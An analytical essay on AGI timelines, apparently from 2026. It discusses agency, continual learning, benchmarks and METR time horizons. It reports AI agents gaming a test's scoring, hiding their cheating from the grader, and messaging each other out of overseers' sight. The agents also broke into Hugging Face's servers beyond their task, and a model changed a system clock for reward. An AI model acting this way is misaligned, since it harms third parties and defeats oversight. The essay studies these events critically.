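Others point out that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, even if it places no value on its own existence. Meadows accepts this about agents but denies that LLMs will become agents, so he thinks the argument doesn't apply to them. He dismisses the blackmail test because the researchers prompted Claude to play a part. He says they closed that copy of the model afterwards and Claude went back to "happily dying a billion times a day".

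He also thinks an agent needs, at a minimum, a lasting reward signal, a state that persists, and a way to act on the world to bring it closer to what the agent wants. He calls his overall view a strong hunch.

Defending a variable isn't enough to make something an agent worth worrying about. A thermostat set to 20°C that senses 17°C turns on the heating until the error disappears. It changes the world to fit its "prediction", as a sweating body does, but people don't fear it. A participant in the online thread *faul_sname's Shortform* argues that a self-regulating system probably isn't powerful if it acts only when something disturbs it, and is effectively a maximiser without limits if it also works to prevent future disturbances.

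The second half of this is too strong, because ants store food and maintain their nests against future trouble without trying to control everything around them. But the thread is right on the important point. An agent's power depends on how far ahead and how far away it can achieve its aims, and having a body to maintain does not determine that.

### How training by reward can produce goal pursuit

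Another of Meadows's readers argues that training by reward will select for agency because agency is useful, just as evolution did. The basic mechanism is easy to show. Suppose that a model in training takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts. The shortcut always earns the reward, while the intended method earns it 10% of the time. If each round of training makes a method more common in proportion to how often it succeeds, then

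new odds of the shortcut = old odds × (1 ÷ 0.1)

The shortcut's odds grow tenfold each round, so its share goes from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. Real training takes much smaller steps, but in the same direction. If the intended method can never work on a task, every reward goes to some kind of shortcut.

None of this requires the model to have anything to gain or lose. Natural selection works in much the same way, and it produced the ant's search for food. Over many different tasks, general habits, such as trying another approach when one fails, should matter more than tricks that work only once. A system with enough of these habits pursues goals in practice.

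Meadows replies that reward works well in games like Go, where a program can play itself endlessly and the winner is always clear, but that almost nothing in real life is like that. He expects a set of excellent specialised tools. Writing in 2025, he also pointed out that AI agents struggled to order a burrito.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* contains some direct evidence that his readers were right. OpenAI reviewed the training of an internal model and found that the model had increasingly probed off-limits parts of its environment. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was working on and changed the time. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

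This is still weaker evidence than an experiment, because OpenAI reviewed its own training runs after something had gone wrong and did not train a second model without those rewards for comparison. But the behaviour became more common during training, as we would expect from the arithmetic.

### The July break-in

That internal model provided the best test so far of whether a system with nothing at stake can act like an agent. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit known software flaws. Each AI agent had to use a particular flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

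Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened instead. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw could not be used for an attack. Starting on 8 July, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one.

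The agents wrote and acted as if they wanted to pass the test. Within hours they worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

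OpenAI had trained for this very persistent behaviour. CyberScoop quotes the company describing the main model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents turned to the break-in mostly when they had no legitimate way to succeed.

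The incident also bears on the requirements that Constantin and Meadows set:

- **Causes.** The agents ran experiments. They changed something in the test, or arranged for a signal when an agent submitted its work, and watched what happened.
- **A lasting state.** The weights did not change and each run eventually ended, but the messages remained. The agent that started the exchange passed its research to a newer one with the same task, which went on to direct hundreds of others.
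- **Acting on the world.** They plainly did this, on another company's servers.
- **A stake in staying alive.** There is little sign of one. Some agents risked failing their own task, or ended their own run, to get information for the rest. Others recruited them for this, often choosing agents that had little of their budget left.
- **Goals that survive a new description.** The incident doesn't really test this. The agents kept trying to pass for days, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some stopped reasoning about their own task and worked for what they called the "swarm".

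The agents that gave up their own runs are more like worker ants than like Meadows's amoeba. The break-in happened even though self-preservation does not explain what these agents did.

The attack also happened without much malice. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. When it began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. At least one refused altogether, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that when some agents objected on ethical grounds, others carried on in their place.

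All these accounts of motives depend on text that the models wrote before acting. Jaeger would probably call this text mimicry, and it may not reflect what caused the models' behaviour. The investigators had only six days, and there was so much text that they left most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The actions themselves are much less uncertain, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

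According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both reported similar problems in the following weeks, saying that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release.

### Marcus's reply

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the break-in shows much less than people think. He writes that a person at OpenAI launched it without a physical firewall or the company's ordinary guardrails, either of which would have prevented it. "It was a drill", he says, and AI doesn't count as uncontrollable if people have to give it such a head start. He does accept that today's AI is poorly controlled.

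OpenAI's tests partly support him. When the company repeated the test, adding the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for customers could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These are early results from a company with an interest in reassuring people, but they make it plausible that ordinary safeguards would have stopped this attack.

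However, people at OpenAI launched only a test that was supposed to stay inside the company. The agents chose to attack Hugging Face, planned the attack and decided how to divide the work. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Hugging Face had not agreed to a drill.

Marcus's point is about control rather than agency. Good safeguards are a reason not to worry about a model, but they don't show that it has no aims. OpenAI's technical report also says that companies often train and test models without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the conditions in July were not unusual.

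His claim that people can still switch these systems off is better supported. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and later shut down the main model. But OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, nine days after they had broken in. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for each other in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Still, the incident was neither a takeover nor a failed attempt at one.

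### The agency each argument needs

The far-off argument and the takeover argument need agency in different senses.

| Sense of agency | Ant | AI agents in July 2026 | Would a takeover need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal persistently and finding new ways round obstacles | Yes, within narrow limits | Yes, for days, on computers | Yes, for much longer and against resistance |
| Making and maintaining itself | Yes | No | Not while people or other machines keep it running |
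| Keeping its goal when its picture of the world changes | Probably not | Untested | Probably, to keep control for years |
| Understanding other people and their society | No | Partly | Enough to get round people, but not enough to care about them |

The argument that artificial general intelligence is far off has to rely on the second row rather than the first, because machines already pursue assigned goals. Its proponents must then show that a system that does not maintain itself can't match people at cognitive work. Meadows and Jaeger don't show this. They define general intelligence to include having goals of one's own, so someone who uses another definition has no reason to agree with them.

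A takeover requires the kind of agency in the first row of the table, whether the goal came from evolution, a programmer or a badly designed reward. The July agents had this kind of agency for a few days, in a task with a clear score. Outlasting human opposition for years would require much more of the same kind of agency.

The two senses may still be connected. Perhaps only something that has to keep itself alive can hold on to a goal for years, because hunger and danger keep returning it to that goal. Some of the July agents drifted from their own tasks within days, which fits this idea, although they moved to each other's projects rather than stopping. Researchers could test the idea by running AI agents for months with nothing at stake and seeing whether their goals last.

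## Learning from little data and learning while in use

One argument that artificial general intelligence is far off is that animals learn quickly and keep learning all their lives, while current AI does neither and nobody knows how to change that. This argument doesn't depend on having a body or goals of one's own, because desk work, like foraging, requires learning from few trials.

The argument concerns two separate abilities. Sample efficiency is how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Continual learning is the ability to learn from experience while in use and retain what was learned, without losing earlier skills. Someone who learns a card game in five minutes but forgets it by the next morning is sample-efficient but poor at continual learning.

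### How much data machines need

The six unsolved problems listed in the Effective Altruism Forum post include learning from little data and learning while in use. According to the post, an image model needs about 1,000 photographs to recognise bananas 91% of the time, whereas a person needs one or two. The post also says that MuZero, a program that learned 57 Atari games, could not play a 58th.

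A longer post on the same forum, from October 2025, puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. AGI must learn from as little data as people do and cope equally well with new situations.
2. LLMs do well on tests that resemble their training data and fail on problems that don't.
3. More data won't fix this, because developers are running out of text and have no comparable supply of recorded actions.
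4. Pure trial and error won't fix it either. It worked for Go, but not for games with far more possible actions, such as StarCraft II.
5. So AGI needs a new approach, and even one discovered today would take more than seven years to mature.

The gap in step 1 is large. A child of thirteen has probably heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as much. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the ratio at a million. But the model also learns law, medicine and dozens of languages from that text, so the gap per thing learned must be much smaller, though nobody has a good way to measure it.

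### Checking the AlphaStar figure

The first forum post's most striking comparison is with AlphaStar, a program that Google DeepMind trained to play StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 games between people. At ten minutes a game,

971,000 × 10 minutes = 9.71 million minutes = 18.5 years of non-stop play

According to the post, a person could reach the same level with a thousand to ten thousand times less experience, which probably overestimates how fast people learn. DeepMind reported that the program was better than 84% of human players at this stage. Since 18.5 years is about 162,000 hours, the post's estimate would mean that a beginner could get that good in 16 to 162 hours. Several hundred hours seems more realistic.

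AlphaStar then practised against other versions of itself. The post says this took 60,000 years of play, while Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, gives 200 years. The two figures count different things. In January 2019 DeepMind gave 200 years as the most that any single agent had played in an early version. The version that reached Grandmaster level later that year came from a league of 12 agents, which trained for 44 days with 16,000 games running at once for each agent:

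12 × 16,000 × 44 days = 8.4 million days = about 23,000 years

That assumes the games ran at normal speed. At 2.6 times normal speed, which is plausible for games between programs, the total would be 60,000 years. The post's figure is therefore roughly right for the whole league.

A professional who has played ten hours a day for ten years has about 4.2 years of non-stop play behind them.

| What is counted | Years of play | Multiple of the professional's |
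|---|---|---|
| Human games that AlphaStar imitated | 18.5 | 4 |
| One agent in the early version | up to 200 | 48 |
| One agent in the final version, if the league played 60,000 years | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| The whole league | 60,000 | 14,000 |

The last row fairly measures what it took to produce the final player, because each agent improved by playing the others. However, AlphaStar started with no knowledge, while a human beginner at StarCraft already knows what a map, an army and a wall are.

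Sublime also mentions that the early AlphaStar could play only one of the game's three sides, and only on maps it had trained on, whereas even weak human players can handle a new map. This failure matters more than the number of years of practice, because a company can generate thousands of years of practice cheaply, but that helps little if what the system learns doesn't carry over to the next map.

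### Why good results don't carry over

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made this point about LLMs in November 2025, in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He imagined two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, only more so.

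The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes this remark in *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 Yale Review essay on why AI systems are excellent at some problems and bad at others that look similar. Among other examples, she describes how researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Every model in the test did substantially worse with the extra details.

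Mitchell also warns that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. One network was good at spotting malignant skin lesions partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. She traces the unevenness to the way LLMs learn. People and other animals explore and intervene to find things out, while a model in training predicts the next word of text that others wrote.

The models that failed the kiwi problem are long out of date, and newer models can prove theorems, but their abilities are still uneven. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, but can't do his video editor's job.

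### Why training overwrites old skills

An editor gets better over months of working for the same person, and an LLM doesn't, because its weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. Developers could keep training it on its own work, but a network that learns something new tends to lose what it knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it more than 35 years ago in tiny networks, and it still affects modern LLMs, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

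A network with only two weights is enough to show the cause. Its output is

output = w₁ × first input + w₂ × second input

Task A is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and the network has learned to do this with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Task B is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The network then trains on task B alone. Because the second input is 0, w₂ has no effect on the error and stays at 1. Training raises w₁ from 1 to 3, which solves task B, but on task A the network now outputs 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

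The network could do both tasks with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Training on B alone couldn't find these weights because B's examples don't penalise mistakes on A. Training does find them if the examples alternate between A and B.

Developers mix old and new examples when they train a model in one big run. This is much harder for a model that is learning at a customer's office, because the developer would have to keep the old data and train on it again alongside each new lesson, and every customer would need a separate set of weights. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz asks what would happen to that learning when a new model replaces the old one every two months.

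Brains seem to avoid the problem partly by storing memories in different places. As Transformer explains, the hippocampus records new experiences quickly in groups of neurons that overlap very little, and the neocortex adjusts slowly. The model of an ant's route memory works similarly, since each new view changes only 1% of the connections.

### What a long context or a notes file can replace

An LLM can also learn without changing its weights, through in-context learning, which uses information in the model's context. The context is all the text the model can take into account at once. If it includes the rules of an invented game, the model can play that game, and it can often work out a rule from a few examples.

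Patel describes the bet AI companies are making. Training is extremely wasteful, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. Users need the model to learn quickly within a conversation, and it has been getting better at this. New employees often take six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could simply keep six months of work in its context.

Suppose an office worker reads, hears and writes 40,000 words a day. Over six months, or 125 working days, that makes 5 million words, or nearly 7 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). Leading models in 2026 have contexts of around a million tokens, so six months of text would not fit, and video would take up far more space. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so seven times as much text means about 49 times as many comparisons.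 Newer designs skip many of these comparisons, and the optimists whose case Patel describes hope that a couple more years of progress will remove the limit on length.

The cheaper alternative is to have the model write what it has learned in a notes file, which the program puts into the context next time. This works well for facts, instructions and working code. In the July break-in, one agent passed its research to another in messages, and the second agent built on it.

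Notes work badly for skills that are hard to put into words, such as riding a bicycle. In the robot tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra did worse at the task when given a written description of a demonstration. Notes are also useful only if the model records what will matter later, and they leave less space for the task itself. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their past but can't form new lasting memories. People with this condition can do a lot with a notebook, but few employers would hire them for a job such as running a department.

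Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that in-context learning falls somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning, and he doubts that the gap with human learning will hold AI back much. The blogger Scott Alexander is less sure. In *My AI Opinions* he gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. One reason he gives that it might take longer is that memory could become a bottleneck that "hackish scratchpads can't compensate for".

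### Research on continual learning

It is surprisingly easy to mistake a clever system for one that learns. A better model scores higher on a series of tasks even if it remembers nothing from one to the next. Continual Learning Bench, which Snorkel AI describes on its site, deals with this by running each system twice, once with its memory and once without:

gain = score with memory − score without memory

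A system that scores 60% with memory and 50% without it has a gain of ten points, while one that scores 80% both times has learned nothing. At launch, the best systems reached about 25% on a normalised version of this scale. Plain in-context learning did better than more elaborate memory systems, one of which cost eight times as much and produced a third of the gain. Snorkel AI sells training data, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but running every system with and without memory is a sound way to look for them.

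Other researchers are trying to move what a model learns in context into its weights. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT proposed using one model as both a "teacher", which has a worked example in its context, and a "student", which does not. The student attempts the task, and training adjusts its weights so that its predictions come closer to the teacher's. Because the student learns from its own attempts, its weights seem to move less than they would if it copied somebody else's answers. The model forgot much less than with ordinary training, and one model learned several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones, though that is still far less than learning through months in a job.

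Richard Sutton is more confident. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes him as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backpropagation. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. But the main published evidence for the method concerns a different problem, which is that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton and colleagues showed that accuracy on each new task fell from 89% to 77% over a long series of image tasks. Continual backpropagation prevents this loss by constantly resetting a few little-used neurons, but it doesn't by itself protect what the network has already learned.

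Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to Transformer. By late November no company had publicly shown such a solution, and Patel was still saying that models lacked basic learning abilities.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the ability to learn a new game

ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is the best public test of how quickly a machine learns something new. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the aim, so it has to press buttons, see what changes, work out the goal and then reach it. Each game has several levels, which keep adding new elements. The games need no language or outside knowledge beyond basics such as objects and counting.

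People can solve 100% of the games without preparation. This means that untrained people solved every game in the set, not that every person could solve all of them. The score also depends on efficiency. In outline,

score for a level = (actions a good human player needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

A model scores 25% on a level if it takes 20 actions where the person took 10, 1% if it takes 100, and 0% if it never finishes. Trying everything until something works therefore earns almost no points.

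Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. If Astra had finished every level equally efficiently, 62.7% would mean it used about 26% more actions than the human player. A score of 0.50% would mean 14 times as many actions as the human player, although the early models probably failed most levels.

The foundation scored Astra at 99.9% on the same day. The scores differ because of the harness, the program that connects the model to the game and decides what goes into its context. A long game produces more text than is useful to keep, so the harness has to drop or summarise some of it. The 62.7% score comes from the standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. The foundation got the 99.9% score by letting Astra use context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

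The foundation sensibly uses 62.7% to compare models. But if OpenAI didn't design the features around such games, the higher score also helps show whether a machine can learn them as efficiently as a person, since people use their own memories too. The 37-point gap shows how much learning in context depends on what stays in the context. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI has since released a newer Astra and Google has released a model called Gemini Neon, so even the standard score may be out of date.

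The October 2025 forum post proposed testing an LLM on a video game it had never seen, and said the LLM was sure to fail. ARC-AGI-3 is a simple version of that test, and a model passed it within a year. The rise in scores also answers part of Mitchell's complaint, because a player can't do well on ARC-AGI-3 without exploring. It is no longer true that LLMs have made no progress on data efficiency or generalisation.

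The scores don't show that models have become better at continual learning. Astra's weights stay fixed during a game, and it will start from nothing the next day unless its notes are saved. The scores also don't show how Astra acquired the ability. The foundation keeps the test games secret, so developers can't train on the answers, but they can train on thousands of similar games they make themselves. Sutskever's first student would do well on this test after 10,000 hours of practice on such games.

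The ability still seems narrow. Demonstrations in images didn't help Astra handle objects either. In November 2026 Patel still listed how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game as one of the main differences between people and AI. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects that during 2027 AI will become able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop. But his median date for full automation is 2040, so he evidently thinks a lot would still be missing.

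### A proof that learning can't succeed

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and other cognitive scientists have made a much stronger claim, which no test score could refute. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, their 2024 paper, argues that learning from data can never produce human-like behaviour, because the computation would take too long.

They imagine an engineer in an ideal position. She can collect error-free examples of situations and of what a person would do in them. She only has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that gives a human-like response slightly more often than random choice would. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, as long as the time it takes does not grow too quickly as situations become more complex. If describing a situation takes n symbols, n³ steps would be acceptable and 2ⁿ would not. For n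 = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The proof connects her task to a known hard problem. In that problem, someone receives a stream of examples, each a string of symbols with a yes-or-no label. Either some short program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to find out which. Mathematicians have shown that a fast method for this would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. The argument then runs as follows:

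1. Suppose a fast method for learning human-like behaviour exists.
2. Give it the labelled strings, as if they were situations and people's responses.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the program beats guessing, a perfect short program must exist. If it doesn't, none exists.
5. The method has then solved the hard problem quickly, which is almost certainly impossible. So there is no such method.

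Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected to step 2 later the same year. The labelled strings in the hard problem can come from any source, including one whose pattern is as well hidden as that of a secret code. Human behaviour is one particular source with a lot of structure. A method could learn well from people and still fail on the coded strings, in which case step 2 doesn't work. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn from every possible source. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn to tell cats from dogs, which neural networks have done for years.

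Guerzhoy thinks the proof would be hard to repair, because someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to do mathematics with it. They would also have to account for how any actual learning system favours some patterns over others, which lets it learn from limited data.

His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, though it doesn't show that learning from data will succeed. Even a repaired proof would be little help in predicting dates, because it would show how the time needed grows as situations get more complex, but not how long it takes at the complexity people deal with. It would also concern only behaving like a person, and an AI could match people's results at work while behaving quite differently.

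### How soon a missing idea could arrive

Alexander has argued that it would be little comfort if the forum posts were right that AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet. AI companies now mostly scale up their existing methods because that still works. If it stopped working, they could all switch their researchers and computers to looking for a new method at the same time, and they would probably find one if it exists.

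One reader of the October 2025 post pointed out that LLMs were the subject of a few obscure papers in 2018 and were winning medals in mathematics competitions seven years later, which would have sounded absurd as a prediction in 2018. The post's author replied that LLMs still weren't AGI, so the example doesn't show that a new method could get all the way there in seven years. This is correct, but it only supports the claim that AGI might take longer, and the post had put the chance at less than one in a thousand. Even one precedent for such fast progress makes that number look much too low.

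The next method would also have advantages that LLMs lacked in 2018, including far more computing power, better software and many more experts. But good ideas may be getting harder to find. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that this is probably already happening in AI research.

Today's models could also speed up the search even if they never become AGI. *beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a LessWrong post, doesn't expect the current type of model to be enough, but gives a 50% chance that such models will find a better design by 2030.

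### Why Patel shortened his forecast

Patel's change of mind is interesting because he had been one of the best-known proponents of the argument about learning. In June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", according to Transformer. He added in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that companies would not need to drill models in so many separate skills if they were close to a system that learned like a person. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), he doubted that training had become much more sample-efficient in recent years. It seemed to him that companies had mostly given their models more and better data.

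By the autumn, Patel expected advanced AI much sooner than he had before. HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reports a mid-October interview in which he expected AI to match people across all cognitive domains in "a couple years". He mentioned an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months, but this is weak evidence because the employee would not say why. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argued that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. At the start of the year, he would have said this would take most of a decade.

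He still thinks the models are poor learners. In his reply to critics on 24 November, he said that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that those who believe GPT-6 could automate all office work are "totally wrong". But he now thinks AI itself could fix the problem. If it becomes as good as the best people at AI research, he expects a year of its work to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That work could produce systems that learn and generalise as people do, even though the AI doing it could not learn that way itself.

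His main evidence is that models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. They did so largely through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, without inventing profound new theories. Patel thinks the lack of new theories is a limitation in mathematics, where the aim is understanding, but matters much less in AI research, where a company only needs a change that improves the next model. He also cites METR's finding that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, although he was predicting AGI within a couple of years even before METR published it.

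One of Douglas's examples is the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. He believes researchers could have invented it two years earlier, because its central component was already known. If the missing idea about learning is also a new combination of known parts, a tireless search might find it.

Critics of Patel object that researchers must first decide what to measure, and that this is most of the work. He replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters a new game. He also cites a study he helped run, which found that better data explained more of the progress in text prediction from 2019 to 2026 than better network designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering and the use of model-generated text, methods that AI researchers can use without being experts in other fields. The same fact worried him in June. If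 progress came mostly from better data, AI may be able to continue it, but past progress is then little evidence that anyone knows how to build a better learner.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepts much of what Patel says about speed but rejects his conclusion. He expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run huge numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

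The disagreement therefore depends on whether a better way of learning can be found by trying many variations and keeping whatever raises a score. Continual Learning Bench already provides one such score. However, the search can produce systems that score well without having the ability the score was meant to measure, as often happens in AI agents' work. Researchers could check for this by giving the winning system an ordinary job for six months and comparing its work in the last week with its work in the first.

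## The case that AI research will soon be automated

Patel expects AI to find a better way of learning because he expects it to become very good at AI research, and the near-term argument relies on the same expectation. The first three steps of that argument are that AI's measured abilities are rising fast, that AI will soon do most of the work of AI research, and that it will then quickly become better than human experts at nearly everything. There is a lot of evidence for the first step, some for the second and very little for the third.

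### What a time horizon measures

Much of the evidence that AI is becoming more capable comes from METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans.

METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model try the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at any task length and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. Fox says in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the best models of 2023 could do tasks that take people a few minutes, such as fixing simple bugs. More recent models can do tasks that take people eight hours or more, such as building a complete software library.

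The curve has the form

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ length of the task)^k

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the first horizon is 10.7 times as long as the second, so k is about 0.585. That is enough to work out the rest of the curve:

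| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 11% |

The last row is only a rough guide because it goes far beyond most of METR's tasks. But the table shows that a model with a five-hour horizon is not reliable at all shorter tasks, since this one failed about one in five half-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and the model itself may finish in minutes what takes a person an afternoon.

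### From two days' work to a month's

In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. To get from there to a working month takes

log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4 doublings

METR originally estimated that horizons double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised figures of January 2026, puts the newer rate at tenfold growth a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Other recent estimates are closer to four months. As of May 2026, a month-long horizon is about 14 months away if horizons double every four months, and about 24 months away if they double every seven.

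| One doubling every | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2027 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | May 2028 | June 2030 |

The starting point is less certain than these dates suggest. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and others that it can't, and that the best models now solve some of the hardest. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. At four months per doubling, a model with a month-long horizon should have appeared by the summer of 2026 if the true figure was 66 hours, but would appear in October 2027 if it was 5.

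Newer measurements haven't solved this problem. METR's *Featured Research* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 from 22 September 2026 but shows no time horizon for it.

The dates are also for a 50% success rate. If the curve keeps the slope it had for Opus 4.5, a model needs another 3.4 doublings to succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time. If each doubling takes four months, that would happen around August 2028.

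And the trend may bend. *METR Time Horizons* expects slower growth by 2027, once training by reward takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget. On the other hand, someone who can run a two-month project may need few new skills to run a four-month one, so later doublings could be quicker. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before:

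4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40 months

After 40 months the horizon would be infinite. Data from a few years can't easily distinguish this from steady growth.

It is also unclear what time horizon would amount to automated research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario AI 2027, used to base its forecasts of automated coding on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now say this method has "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to full automation.

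### Tasks that are easy to check

Horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' work. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about 320 hours on the easily checked tasks and five to eight hours on the randomly picked ones.

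Mathematics is the clearest example of a field with checkable answers. Developers can train a model by rewarding it for correct answers to maths problems, and this takes little human effort because a program can mark most attempts. This probably explains much of models' recent progress in mathematics, and it is a reason not to expect equally fast progress in every field.

It is easy to check whether a change to the code makes training run faster. It is expensive to check whether an idea that works in a small model is worth trying in the next big one, so researchers mostly have to use their judgement. Step 1 is therefore true of a large and valuable class of tasks, and it gives a good reason to expect AI to do much of the coding in AI research, but less reason to expect it to do the rest of the job.

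### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

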